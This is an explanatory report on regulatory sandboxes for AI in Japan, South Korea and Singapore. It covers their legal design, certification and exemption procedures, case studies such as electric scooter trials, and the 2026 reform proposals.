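# Regulatory sandboxes for AI in Japan, South Korea and Singapore

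## What a regulatory sandbox is and why governments use one for AI

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a new product for a limited time, under restrictions and supervision agreed with a public authority. The word "sandbox" comes from computing, where programmers run untrusted code in a closed environment so that it cannot damage anything outside. Financial regulators opened the first regulatory sandboxes in 2016, and governments have since applied the idea to vehicles, medicine and artificial intelligence (AI).

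Japan, South Korea and Singapore all use sandboxes for AI, but on different legal bases. Japanese officials help a firm design its trial to fit within existing law. South Korean ministries suspend rules for named projects or places. Singaporean agencies relax licensing requirements in some sectors, and separately run AI testing programmes that do not relax any rules. In each country, firms hope to find out whether their products work and whether they may sell them. Authorities hope for what specialists call regulatory learning, which is a change in what a regulator knows, or in the rules it makes, that results from a trial.

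### The five working parts

Most sandboxes have five parts: admission, legal relief, limits on the trial, reporting, and exit. All five appear in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the paper that proposed the first scheme. It came from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers.

To be admitted, a product had to belong to financial services, be new or significantly different from what the market already offered, and be likely to benefit consumers. The firm also had to need a sandbox to test it and to have put enough work into understanding the rules and reducing the risks.

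Legal relief means any suspension, relaxation or clarification of a rule that the scheme gives a participant, and the FCA proposed several forms of it. A firm without a licence could get a restricted one, valid only for the test. A licensed firm could get a waiver of a particular rule, written guidance on how the rule applied to its test, or a letter promising that the FCA would take no enforcement action over the test. The letter bound only the regulator, so customers could still sue. The FCA also could not waive rules that came from European Union law, which then applied in the UK. Every later scheme has a similar limit, because an authority can relax only the rules it has power over.

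The FCA's first example of how to limit a trial involved an algorithm that gives investment advice. The firm would offer it to a small number of consumers, and human advisers would check each recommendation before any transaction went through. The FCA wanted to settle compensation and other safeguards case by case, and to keep every test small enough that it could not endanger the financial system. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a manual for regulators, mentions trials lasting from eight to ten weeks and others lasting several years. The longer trials are typically for immature technologies such as autonomous vehicles.

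Before the trial starts, the firm and the regulator agree on what to measure, how often to send data and what counts as an incident. In the FCA's design, the firm also submitted a final report for the regulator to review. The OECD also advises collecting baseline data first. Without it, nobody can tell afterwards whether the product changed anything.

When a product exits the sandbox, it either comes under ordinary law or is shut down. According to the OECD, the authority may prohibit the product, approve it under existing licences, or approve it on condition that the product or the law changes. A trial that runs exactly as planned does not entitle the firm to approval.

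### Origin and spread

The FCA wrote its paper because the UK Treasury, following a recommendation from the Government Office for Science, had asked whether such a scheme was feasible. The FCA wanted to promote competition, and argued that delay and legal uncertainty hurt first movers most. It cited estimates that regulatory uncertainty can lengthen the time to market by about a third and lower a company's valuation by about 15 per cent. One estimate came from medical technology and the other from biopharmaceuticals, so they were at best a rough guide to finance.

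The scheme opened in 2016, and the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* later reviewed its first year. ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, dates the first sandboxes in Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia and Abu Dhabi to the same year. By 2020, the World Bank's *Four years and counting* had found 73 sandboxes for financial technology in 57 countries. Regulators had created more than half of them in 2018 and 2019, when there was little experience to learn from. The World Bank's staff asked whether a sandbox is worth the effort and answered "it depends".

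Sandboxes for AI came next. *Bridging governance and growth* (2026) puts the number of AI sandboxes in July 2026 at 90, in 39 countries. The paper is from the Datasphere Initiative, which keeps an inventory of sandboxes and trains people to design them.

### The deadlock between permission and data

Governments use sandboxes partly to promote competition and partly to break a deadlock in which a regulator will not permit a product without safety data and the firm cannot gather the data without permission. A slide in *規制のサンドボックス制度（新技術等実証制度）について*, a presentation by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, describes the problems on each side. The regulator does not understand the technology, has no precedent, cannot tell how large the risk is, and fears that approving one harmless-looking plan will make it impossible to refuse the next. The firm does not know which rules apply or how to stay within them,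 and has no data to submit because it cannot run a test.

A Japanese start-up faced this deadlock when it wanted to sell cancer insurance for which members pay nothing on joining and split the cost of claims afterwards. Insurance law forbids taking on excessive risk, but the Financial Services Agency had no Japanese precedent or data from which to judge whether this product broke that rule. In 2019 the agency certified a one-year trial with real customers to see whether enough people would join and whether payouts would produce growing losses.

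A trial of this kind supplies the missing data. No amount of data removes the fear of setting a precedent, but the time limit helps, because the authority commits itself only to one trial.

In June 2026, seven members of Japan's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, a government advisory body, applied the argument to AI. In *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*, 落合, 中室 and colleagues (2026) argue that products in fields such as self-driving cars and robotics become safe largely by accumulating data in use, so a rule that stops data collection also stops them from becoming safer. They add that models improve by the month or even the day, while working out whether a new AI service complies with existing law still often takes years. Meanwhile, some services reach Japanese users through the general-purpose chatbots of large foreign companies before their legality is settled. On this account, the deadlock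 mainly holds back firms that ask whether a service is legal before offering it.

The seven sit on a body whose job is reform, and they do not say how many products are stuck. But their proposals include new and stricter rules where the risk calls for them, not only fewer rules. They also note that Japanese law already offers a way out of the deadlock in two areas, through clinical trials in pharmaceutical law and experimental stations in radio law. On this view, a sandbox substitutes for a trial clause that the ordinary statute lacks.

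How severe the deadlock is depends on how the law treats activities it does not mention. If firms may do anything the law does not forbid, a firm can start selling at its own risk. The regulator can then gather data by watching the product in use and collecting complaints, and intervene if necessary. But if the firm needs express permission, it cannot start selling, so there are no data from use for the regulator to collect.

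Critics put South Korea in the second group. *From Fast Follower to Innovation Leader* (2025), a paper from ITIF, an American think tank that argues for lighter technology regulation, contrasts this "positive regulation" with the permissive default in the United States. It also criticizes "shadow regulation", informal guidance with no basis in statute. For example, financial authorities discouraged banks from opening cryptocurrency trading accounts for companies, although no law forbade it.

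ITIF's main example is TADA, a service launched in 2018 that used a gap in the passenger transport law to offer rides in rented eleven-seat vans with drivers. Three courts found it lawful. In March 2020, under pressure from the taxi industry, the National Assembly passed a law against it. The case is weaker evidence than ITIF suggests. If the courts were right, existing law had allowed the service all along, and a temporary permission would have been poor protection against the new legislation that ended it. ITIF's broader complaint does have support in South Korea. KoreaTechDesk reports that two start-up associations, the Korea Startup Forum and the Korea Venture Business Association, have repeatedly asked for a system that allows whatever it does not ban, and for a lasting right to operate for firms that have proved themselves in a sandbox.

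The difference is one of degree. Even countries that allow new products by default require prior approval for some, especially medicines, and for those products the deadlock can arise in any country.

### Schemes that relax rules and schemes that only test

Some schemes called sandboxes do not resolve the deadlock. The FCA's 2015 paper also described a "virtual sandbox", in which firms would try their products on public or shared data without entering the market. Customers could not be harmed, but firms would not need legal relief, and nobody would learn how customers behave when they do not know that they are part of a test.

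The ambiguity has grown with AI. *Global AI Sandboxes*, an overview for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) (Sentinella and Casovan, 2025), reserves "regulatory sandbox" for schemes in which participants can apply for relief from rules, and uses "innovation sandbox" for government trials that offer money or material support. It places Singapore's AI programmes in the second group. The Datasphere Initiative makes a similar distinction. Of the 90 sandboxes in its inventory, 46 are regulatory, 15 are operational (they provide data and a technical environment) and 13 combine the two. The total number of AI sandboxes is therefore a poor guide to how many governments have relaxed a rule.

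Some schemes fall in between. *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes* (Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the one run by Norway's data protection authority, which grants no exemptions from legal requirements or fines. Its staff discuss with each participant how unclear parts of privacy law apply to the project, and their recommendations are not binding. Participants therefore get only clarification, which may be enough for a firm whose main problem is uncertainty but does not help one that faces a clear prohibition.

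As Ruschemeier points out, the principle of equal treatment bars a state from privileging some firms over others, so an authority that exempts one company from a rule has to justify the exemption to that company's competitors. A programme that offers only testing needs less justification and can also produce good technical evidence, but a participant that needed permission before the tests still needs it afterwards.

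### Foundation models, applications and the frontier

An AI sandbox also raises the question of whether to test a foundation model or an application. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which many products are built. An application is a product built for a particular use, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions in a hospital. The two usually come from different companies. A regulator who tests the chatbot learns how it behaves in that hospital, with its patients and the instructions the chatbot was given there. The same foundation model may be used in thousands of other applications that the trial does not test.

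Sandboxes mostly admit AI applications, and Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, launched in July 2025, is typical. According to *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, specialist testers there check generative AI applications for invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. This technical testing by specialists, called assurance testing, is meant to show how far an application can be trusted in its intended use.

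A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A frontier model of one year may be ordinary the next, and the frontier can change faster than a trial runs. The Japanese council members cite Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example of the pace, because the company released it and then withdrew it within days. A firm that builds on such a model may have to replace it halfway through a six-month trial, and the data from the first half then describe a product that no longer exists. Frontier models also make sandboxes harder to supervise. At the November 2025 webinar that led to the OECD article, officials and experts from seven countries left open, among other questions, how public institutions could build the expertise to supervise sandboxes that involve frontier-level systems.

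### The general AI laws of the three countries

The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to take part in an AI sandbox. Japan, South Korea and Singapore have lighter general rules for AI, and many of the legal obstacles to a trial there come from older laws on particular sectors.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a framework law to encourage AI research and use, and it contained no fines when parliament passed it. The obstacles the seven council members list are in other laws: the Road Traffic Act for walking robots, the Medical Practitioners' Act for diagnostic software, the Attorneys Act for legal AI, and the Employment Security Act for automated recruitment. In February 2026, the government's AI policy office and its regulatory reform office jointly asked businesses which rules hindered them, and by June some of the answers had led to reforms.

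South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, summarises the main duties. Providers must tell users when they are dealing with generative or "high-impact" AI and must label some generated content. Operators of high-impact systems must manage risks and ensure human oversight. Extra duties apply to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The science ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except where serious harm occurs. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about 22,500 US dollars), according to the IAPP.

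An amendment to the Act, in force since 21 July 2026, has public agencies consider AI products first and supports people who have difficulty using AI, according to *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) in the business daily 이데일리. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, published in the online newspaper iNews24, 안 (2026) counted nine further bills filed between 22 June and 3 August, all still pending at that point. One would let the state designate and manage models that pose a grave risk to national security or public safety, and another would exempt simple AI-assisted editing from the labelling duty.

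Singapore has no statute specific to AI, according to the 2026 edition of *AI Watch*, a tracker published by the international law firm White & Case. The government instead publishes voluntary frameworks, most recently one for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Binding rules come from laws for specific sectors. For example, a medical device that contains AI must be registered under the Health Products Act before use.

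## Japan: trials arranged to fit within existing law

A firm whose product may conflict with one of these older laws can apply to the project-based regulatory sandbox. The scheme began in June 2018 under a temporary statute, the Act on Special Measures Concerning Productivity Improvement, and became permanent in June 2021 as part of the Industrial Competitiveness Enhancement Act. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's English Q&A, the scheme is open to any industry, and to foreign companies and individuals as well as Japanese firms. Most trials can last three to six months, and participants receive no subsidy.

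Ministers almost never suspend rules for a trial under the scheme, and they may certify one only if its plan breaks no law. Officials mostly provide legal relief by clarifying the rules and helping the firm redesign its trial until the relevant rule does not apply or the firm can comply with it. The government nevertheless gives the impression that rules are suspended, because it promotes the scheme with the slogan "try it first" and describes its trials as taking place outside existing regulations.

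### From consultation to certification

A firm begins at a single contact desk in the Cabinet Secretariat, the office that supports the prime minister and coordinates the ministries. The staff review the number of participants, the sums of money, the place and the activity to look for a version of the trial that is already legal. They also sound out the ministries, help with the application and point the firm to other schemes that might suit it better. This stage has no deadline.

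The firm then writes a demonstration plan, which describes the trial and the laws it touches. The Cabinet Secretariat's collection of legal texts on the scheme sets out the required contents:

- the goal of the trial;
- the technology, the business the firm hopes to build on it, and how the trial will work;
- the dates and the place;
- the participants and how they will give consent;
- the cost and the source of the money;
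- the legal provisions concerned, with an explanation of why the trial does not break them;
- any special exemption the firm wants to use.

If the firm also wants to argue for reform, it adds a hypothesis about the rule, for example that a technology nobody foresaw when the rule was written would achieve the rule's purpose better.

"Participants" here include anyone whose rights or interests the trial might harm, so a firm testing a vehicle has to account for pedestrians as well as riders. The firm must also show that nobody outside this group is at risk. In an outline, the economy ministry suggests fencing off the site or posting assistants.

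The application goes to the ministers who oversee the business and those who oversee the rules. For an electric scooter trial, these were the economy minister, the transport minister and the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police. The ministers in principle have one month to form a view and send it, with the application, to the New Technology Effects Evaluation Committee. The committee, part of the Cabinet Office, has up to 15 part-time members, whom the prime minister appoints for one year at a time.

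The committee makes it harder for a ministry to refuse out of caution alone. A minister who considers a trial illegal has to tell the committee which provision it would breach, what interest that provision protects and which facts amount to the breach. On the official form, ministers are also asked for evidence, such as quantitative data. They must take the committee's opinion into account, but they still make the decision. The committee can also make public recommendations to them through the prime minister, and they must report what they did in response.

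The committee has no deadline for giving its opinion, but once it has done so, the ministers again have one month in principle to issue a certificate. They must certify a plan that fits the government's basic policy, is likely to run smoothly and reliably, and breaks no law. If they refuse, they must give the firm their reasons and a summary of the committee's opinion.

During the trial, the firm shows its certificate to participants when it asks for their consent. It reports progress when ministers ask, reports accidents without delay, and normally submits a final report within three months of the trial ending. Failing to submit a report that ministers have demanded, or submitting a false one, carries a fine of up to 300,000 yen. Ministers can withdraw the certificate if the firm departs from its plan.

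A firm that wants to change its plan needs a new certification, with another committee opinion and the same one-month limits. If an AI developer's plan names a particular foundation model, the developer could have to stop and apply again to replace it. A plan that describes the technology more broadly might avoid this.

After the trial, Article 14 of the Act requires the ministers responsible for the rules to review them in light of technical progress, foreign regulation and other circumstances, and then to take any measures needed to abolish or relax them. The article sets no deadline, and a minister who concludes that a rule should stay does not have to change it. The article also does not mention tightening rules, although a trial might reveal a danger that calls for a stricter one.

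### Four ways to make a trial lawful

The Cabinet Secretariat's presentation lists four ways of arranging a trial so that it breaks no law.

**A trial can be kept outside a rule's definitions.** Riding an electric scooter on a public road required a driving licence, so two scooter companies let people without licences ride on university campuses, which did not count as public roads.

A trial can fit within existing law by complying with the rule in a new setting. The drug company Taisho wanted to sell non-prescription medicines from a vending machine inside a railway station's ticket gates, but only a licensed shop with qualified staff may sell them. Taisho therefore set up the machine as part of a licensed shop, where a pharmacist or registered seller decided whether each sale could go ahead.

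**A trial can be designed so that it does not count as a business.** Some laws regulate an activity only when someone does it as a business. The company Crypto Garage tested a platform on which professional traders could exchange cryptocurrency and ordinary money simultaneously. It admitted only a few exchange operators, capped the trial at one year and charged nothing, so the activity did not count as a business.

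A trial could stay within existing law by running the new method alongside the old one. The law required estate agents to give tenants certain documents on paper, so in a trial of electronic documents, the agents also posted signed and stamped paper copies in advance.

The Cabinet Secretariat's English outline (2025) lists only three methods because it classifies the cryptocurrency platform as another case of staying outside a rule's definitions.

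All four methods protect people well, because the legal safeguards stay in place or the trial moves somewhere they are not needed. But the closer a trial stays to existing law, the less it can show about what would happen if the law changed. Tenants who had already received paper documents could say whether the electronic ones were convenient, but their experience could not show what happens when an electronic document fails to arrive and there is no paper copy. The vending machine trial could not show how safe sales would be without a qualified person approving them.

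### The special exemption

If redesigning the trial can't make it fit within existing law, a firm can ask ministers for a special exemption before applying for certification. It must propose another way to achieve the safety or other protection that the rule provides. Ministers consult the evaluation committee on this request too, with similar one-month limits, but they can extend the time by notifying the firm and the committee every month.

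Ministers can make exemptions from cabinet orders and ministerial ordinances by amending rules at the same level. An exemption from a statute must itself be made by statute, so a minister alone cannot grant it.

One of the 31 plans that ministers had certified by December 2023 used a special exemption. The start-up Frich wanted to test peer-to-peer insurance, in which people contribute small amounts to help one another. The government created an exemption from one item in the cabinet order that implements the Insurance Business Act. The exemption took effect on 13 March 2020, the day Frich received its certificate, and allowed a one-year trial from the start of the service. The cancer insurance that the Financial Services Agency had certified in 2019 was also peer-to-peer but needed no exemption.

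The English outline, whose list runs to March 2025, shows no further exemptions. It warns applicants that this option takes longer to prepare.

### The grey-zone and new-business schemes

Two older schemes, dating from January 2014, serve firms that want to start a business without a trial. Under the grey-zone scheme (グレーゾーン解消制度), a firm describes its planned business and asks the responsible minister whether a specific legal provision applies to it. The minister must publish a reply with reasons, in principle within a month.

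The new-business scheme (新事業特例制度) is for firms that know a rule blocks their plans. They can request an exemption and, if a minister certifies their business plan, use it to operate commercially. Ministers can choose whether to consult the evaluation committee. Japan also has regional sandboxes, which relax rules within designated areas.

| | Project-based sandbox | Grey-zone scheme | New-business scheme |
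|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Run a time-limited trial | Find out whether a rule applies | Operate a business under an exemption |
| What the firm receives | Certificate that the plan breaks no law; rarely, an exemption | Published answer with reasons | Certified business plan, with an exemption if needed |
| Evaluation committee | Must give an opinion | Has no role | Gives an opinion if ministers ask |
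| Economy ministry cases to March 2026 | 21 | 302 | 16 |

The counts come from *規制のサンドボックス制度、グレーゾーン解消制度及び新事業特例制度の活用結果（令和8年1月～3月）* (2026), a report by the economy ministry (経済産業省) on cases for which it is responsible. They suggest that most firms want to know how existing law applies to them, which is also the easiest thing for a ministry to provide.

Even a simple answer can take a long time. The one-month limit starts only when a firm submits its formal question, so it does not cover the preliminary consultation. The three grey-zone replies that the ministry lists for early 2026 came 21 to 28 days after the formal question. Firms began 125 preliminary consultations between late June 2024 and March 2025. Of these, 26 had lasted more than six months since officials first approached the ministry responsible for the rule. Only 21 of the 125 had led to a formal question, and 18 to a reply.

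Firms can use the sandbox and the grey-zone scheme in sequence. Susmed, a medical technology company, worked with the National Cancer Center to test a tamper-proof record system for clinical research. Rules on clinical trials called for monitors to visit hospitals and compare reported data with the original records. After the sandbox trial, the authorities clarified that a suitable system could replace these visits. Susmed then used the grey-zone scheme to confirm that the same method was acceptable in another setting, and turned it into a business.

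### Electric scooters, from campus to statute

The best-known case is the electric scooter, which went through both the sandbox and the new-business scheme. Japanese traffic law classed electric scooters as mopeds, so riders needed a licence and a helmet, had to keep to the roadway and could not use cycle lanes. The scooters also needed number plates and had to meet safety standards.

On 17 October 2019, ministers certified two trials by the scooter-sharing companies mobby ride and Luup. People rode on university campuses at top speeds of 15 to 20 km/h, wearing helmets but not needing a licence. The organisers surveyed them on speed, riding location and the need for helmets. The campuses had pedestrians and resembled ordinary streets, but they could not reproduce city traffic.

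The companies then moved to public roads under the new-business scheme. One exemption allowed scooters in cycle lanes at up to 20 km/h. Another made helmets optional on scooters with a top speed of 15 km/h.

On 19 April 2022, parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to create a new vehicle class for scooters with a top speed of 20 km/h. The change took effect on 1 July 2023. Anyone aged 16 or over may ride one without a licence, helmets are optional, and riders may use cycle lanes and cycle paths as well as the roadway.

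More than three and a half years passed between certification and the new law. As the scheme's designers intended, a small trial led to a larger one on public roads and then to a permanent rule for everyone. But the law went further than the trials. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's description, the campus trials waived the licence requirement but still required helmets, the public-road exemption that made helmets optional set a lower speed limit than the law, and neither public-road exemption waived the licence requirement. No trial therefore covered unlicensed riders without helmets at 20 km/h in traffic, so accidents after legalisation happened under untested conditions.

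Reform is quicker when a ministry can act without parliament. From April to June 2019, Panasonic tested household appliances that communicate over power lines. By December, the government had revised its official interpretation of the technical standards to clarify the requirements. Ministers certified a trial of an electric motorbike with pedals on the same day as the scooter trials, and it led to a police notice in June 2021. Such a vehicle can now count as a bicycle when its motor is off, if it meets certain conditions, including that the rider cannot switch modes while moving.

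### Few trials, and only one labelled AI

By 19 March 2025, ministers had certified 33 plans involving 152 businesses and other bodies. That total exaggerates the scheme's size, because 113 were estate agents in the trial of electronic documents. The other 32 plans had 39 participants between them.

Use has also declined. The Cabinet Secretariat lists eleven plans certified in 2019, six in 2020, two in 2021, eight in 2022, two in 2023 and none in 2024. Ministers certified two more in early 2025. One was another medicine vending machine trial by Taisho, and the other was the seventh trial of blockchain notices for financial claims.

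The latest total for all ministries, 33 plans, dates from March 2025. The economy ministry is responsible, alone or with others, for 21 of these, and it certified no more between April 2025 and March 2026. Other ministries may have certified plans in that period, but the lack of new ones from the economy ministry is a bad sign because it has been involved in about two thirds of all cases.

AI is almost absent from the sandbox's trials, although the government names it first among the technologies the sandbox is for. The only item labelled AI in the 2023 list is an unstaffed café where a robot served customers. Ministers certified that trial in June 2021, and the law at issue was the Food Sanitation Act. Neither of the 2025 plans is about AI, so by the government's labels, one trial in 33 is an AI trial. Other trials may have used machine learning, for example one of a service that checked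 bank account applications against electricity company data to detect impostors. But no title on the list mentions generative AI, a chatbot or a foundation model.

The legal design may be part of the reason. A scooter company can avoid the traffic law by moving its trial to a campus, but moving doesn't help an AI service that gives medical or legal advice, because the laws on these professions apply wherever the advice is given. A firm could still keep a professional in charge of every answer, as Taisho did with its vending machine, but that would test the AI only as an assistant to the professional and not as a service that works alone.

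Delay may be another reason. On 24 April 2026, the minister for regulatory reform, Minoru Kiuchi, told a parliamentary committee that firms wait about eight months on average between their first consultation and certification, an answer quoted in the June opinion by 落合, 中室 and colleagues. If ministries keep to the two one-month limits, most of that wait falls in stages without a deadline, chiefly the initial consultation. A firm building on a fast-changing frontier model has to add this wait to the length of the trial.

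Kiuchi also said that some firms had complained about the paperwork, and that about half of the projects start business within about a year of the trial. That rate is respectable for experimental products, but it covers only firms that obtained a certificate, not those that gave up during the consultation.

### The 2026 proposals

In February 2026, members of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council criticised the usual reform process, in which a ministry puts money for a study in the next year's budget, carries it out, discusses the results in an expert panel and only then decides. One member said that AI can overturn the assumptions behind such a study in half a year. On 3 March, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi acknowledged in parliament that this process could not always keep up with AI.

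In June, the Council considered a draft on regulatory reform for the AI era. It proposed faster sandbox trials, starting with AI, and wider use of the grey-zone and new-business schemes. Ministries would set deadlines for their reviews in advance, based on how fast the technology is developing. If a ministry had no budget for a necessary study or trial, it could get support to start sooner. AI firms could take their questions to a single cross-ministry desk, which would pass them on to the right scheme and track progress. The desk would also collect information on cases that did not lead to reform, which the existing schemes rarely use.

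These measures address the delay but not the rule that a plan must break no law. The seven council members argued in their separate opinion that speed would not be enough, because officials demand such rigorous legal reasoning that the procedure becomes cumbersome and only some firms can attempt it. The rule itself seems partly to blame, since it requires a firm to prove, provision by provision, that its trial is legal. The seven think the Japanese scheme compares well with foreign ones on paper, but they want it to produce more ambitious trials. They also suggest giving AI firms that follow official guidelines some assurance about how the law will treat them.

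Takaichi received the Council's report on 29 June. According to the Prime Minister's Office, she promised a prompt cabinet decision on it and backed active use of sandboxes and preset deadlines. Her example was walking robots, which face restrictions even in trials on pavements. The government would clarify the criteria for road-use permits and the robots' status under vehicle law. This could help developers more than a sandbox, because clear criteria apply to everyone and no firm would have to negotiate its own plan.

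She also announced a new AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, which first met on 22 October. The Prime Minister's Office reports that Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara asked for reform principles and an interim summary by the end of the year. Firms could report regulatory obstacles until 30 October, according to the online newspaper 日本時事新聞.

On 24 November, 日本時事新聞 reports, an expert panel took up the questions of how far AI may do work reserved for licensed professionals and who is liable for contracts that AI agents make. The panel planned to meet again on 3 December and settle a basic approach by the end of the year. Its answer on the professions could matter more to medical and legal AI than faster certification would, because the laws reserving work for professionals are hard to design a trial around.

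The Regulatory Reform Promotion Council began a new round of work on 27 November. 日本時事新聞's *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始 AIの士業活用や自動運転、答申は27年5月めど* (2026) reports that the Council set up five working groups, whose first topics include AI in the licensed professions, self-driving cars and robotaxis, and that their recommendations are due around May 2027. Takaichi asked the Council to focus on "creating an environment in which companies can take on new challenges", according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

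As well as loosening rules, the government plans to add penalties to the AI Promotion Act, the news site Nippon.com reported on the same day in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

The largest plan became public in early December. *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026), an article on the German-language news site Sumikai, reports that the government wants to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to make room for AI. This article is the only source for the number, but the plan is consistent with Kihara's October instruction to ministries to re-examine their earlier review of "analogue" rules. A review on this scale would reverse the sandbox's approach, in which a firm has to identify an obstacle and gather evidence before ministers reconsider the rule.

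## South Korea: rules suspended for named projects

South Korea's parliament has given ministers the power to exempt a trial from a statute, which Japanese ministers cannot do. Since 17 January 2019, an amended special act on ICT convergence (the use of information and communications technology in other industries) has let the science minister suspend other laws for a named firm and a named project. This scheme, the ICT regulatory sandbox, is one of eight sandboxes run by six ministries, and many AI applications fall under it.

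The lawyer 박 (2019) argues in *한국형 규제샌드박스 제도 도입경위 및 동향* that officials who suspend a statute are not taking over parliament's job, because parliament also passed the special act that lets them do so, and a special law takes precedence over a general one. The same argument requires every exemption to expire. Without an end date, 박 reasons, an official could in effect repeal a law for good, which the constitution does not allow. Much of the scheme's later trouble comes from this requirement, because exemptions end on a fixed date while law reform has no deadline.

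South Korea had already tried a weaker version of the sandbox. A 2014 law offered temporary permits, but only to a product's developer, and only if the ministries consulted said the product was outside their remit. Almost no products met the second condition, and the government issued four permits from 2015 to 2017. One permit worked as intended. The satellite broadcaster KT Skylife received it in November 2015 for a service that combined satellite and internet delivery, and got its ordinary licence in October 2016 after parliament amended the Broadcasting Act. The 2018 amendment that created the sandbox removed both restrictions and added a way to test products that are not ready for sale.

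### Rapid confirmation and temporary permits

A firm unsure whether a rule applies to its product can ask for rapid confirmation. It describes the planned service to the science ministry, which forwards the request to the relevant ministries and local governments. They have 30 days to state whether the product falls within their remit and whether it needs a licence, according to *한국형 규제 샌드박스 3법 (2)* (2018), a guide to the amendment by the law firm Shin & Kim.

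Under rapid confirmation, a ministry's failure to reply counts as confirmation that no rule applies, according to *규제샌드박스 백서* (2022), a white paper by the prime minister's Office for Government Policy Coordination. A South Korean ministry that is slow to reply therefore loses its chance to object, at least in principle, whereas a firm using Japan's grey-zone scheme has to wait for the minister's answer. Rapid confirmation does not suspend any rules, so it needs no renewal and has no insurance requirement. A firm that learns it needs licences from several ministries can apply for all of them at once through the science ministry.

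A temporary permit lets a firm sell a product for which no suitable standard or licence exists yet. The product must be ready for the market, and the firm must submit evidence that it is safe. The permit lasts up to two years, and the science ministry can renew it once. Meanwhile, the ministries responsible are supposed to write the missing rules. As soon as they have done so, the firm must apply for an ordinary licence. This requirement is meant to stop firms from relying on temporary permits indefinitely.

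The payment company NHN Payco received a temporary permit to send official notices to people's phones instead of by post. The service had to convert recipients' resident registration numbers into linking codes in bulk, and existing law had no explicit provision for this, according to Asia Economy's *Reserve Forces Training Guidance via Mobile... 4 ICT Regulatory Sandbox Cases Approved*. KT, KakaoPay and Naver already had approval for similar services.

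### Demonstration exemptions

A demonstration exemption suspends all or part of a rule so that a firm can test a product within set limits. It is available when standards are unclear or unreasonable, or when another law makes it impossible to apply for a licence. Shin & Kim give the example of a website that connects car owners with scrapyards, a kind of brokering that the Motor Vehicle Management Act bans.

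The applicant does not have to prove beforehand that its product is safe, since the trial is meant to produce that evidence. In return, it reports its results and accepts supervision by the science ministry and the ministry whose rule is suspended. The exemption lasts up to two years and can be extended once by up to two more. A firm that wants a quick result can ask for a shorter trial, such as six months. The authorities can end a trial early if it can no longer achieve its purpose, and can cancel the exemption if problems occur or seem likely.

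Most Japanese trials last a few months, but a South Korean firm may have four years, which is long enough to hire staff, win customers and come to depend on the exemption. The firm gains far more experience of real use, but it also has more to lose when the exemption expires.

### Who decides, and who pays for harm

Permits and exemptions go through the same committee. The science minister chairs it, and 13 of its 20 members are private experts. The ministries concerned normally have 30 days to review an application, and a specialist panel tries to settle disagreements before the full committee votes. The committee considers how innovative the product is, how it would affect users and the market, whether it endangers life or safety, and whether the firm will handle personal information securely. If the committee approves the application, the minister grants the permit or exemption.

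Opposition from an outside group can delay an exemption. AI4Pet, which makes software that helps diagnose eye disease in pets, applied one August. The Korean Veterinary Medical Association objected, citing the principle that vets must treat animals directly and the risks of medical accidents and misuse of drugs. The Office for Government Policy Coordination then formed a council of the association, the company, outside experts and the ministries. Asia Economy's *Five Cases Including AI Animal Health Monitoring Pass Regulatory Sandbox* reports that the company received a two-year exemption the following year. In the trial, vets make the diagnosis and consult the software's analysis. The government could have suspended the rule entirely, but the trial tests the AI only as an assistant, much as a trial in Japan might have.

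The committee can attach conditions on time, place and scale. A ministry that wants a condition has to justify it. The ministry can later relax the condition by agreement with the firm, without another committee vote. A wireless charging trial began with a limit of seven electric buses in Daejeon. The committee later allowed up to 15 electric cargo vehicles in three other cities.

Before starting, the firm must take out liability insurance, and the government helps with the premiums. If the product harms someone, the firm has to prove that it did not act intentionally or negligently. Ordinarily the injured person would have to prove that it did. An early bill would have denied firms this defence. 박 explains that the drafters came to consider that too harsh on firms with new services, so they allowed the defence and required insurance in exchange. The reversed burden of proof is especially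 useful to people harmed by AI, who can rarely find out why a model behaved as it did.

### Exemptions that expire before the law changes

Under the original rules, a firm could run a safe and popular service for four years and then have to close because a ministry had not finished revising the law. Parliament has tried twice to prevent this.

The 2021 amendment requires ministries to revise the rules underlying a temporary permit within the permit's maximum term of four years. If they are unavoidably late, the permit continues until they finish. But Cha's *Increased Effectiveness of ICT Regulatory Sandbox... Mandatory Regulatory Reforms Within 4 Years* reports that this extension does not apply if the rule that has to change is a statute. A ministry cannot make parliament pass a bill, so a firm's permit could still expire before the statute changes.

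Demonstration exemptions followed in 2022. A firm can now use its results to ask for the law to be revised. The ministry responsible reviews the need and reports to the sandbox committee. If the committee finds that the product is safe and the law should change, the ministry must start revising it immediately, and the Regulatory Reform Committee considers any disagreement. Cha explains in *Ministry of Science and ICT Enhances Effectiveness of ICT Regulatory Sandbox* that once the revision has begun, the exemption can become a temporary permit that lasts until the revision is complete. This is not possible if another law clearly prohibits the product.

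Both exceptions affect the firms that most need help, since the demonstration exemption exists partly for products that a statute forbids. However, the exceptions might not be applied strictly. The law firm gave scrap brokering as an example of a prohibited business, but Lim's *Extension of Regulatory Exemptions for Mobile Electronic Notifications* reports that in February 2023 the science ministry extended the exemption of a mobile service for comparing scrapyards' offers until the law changed.

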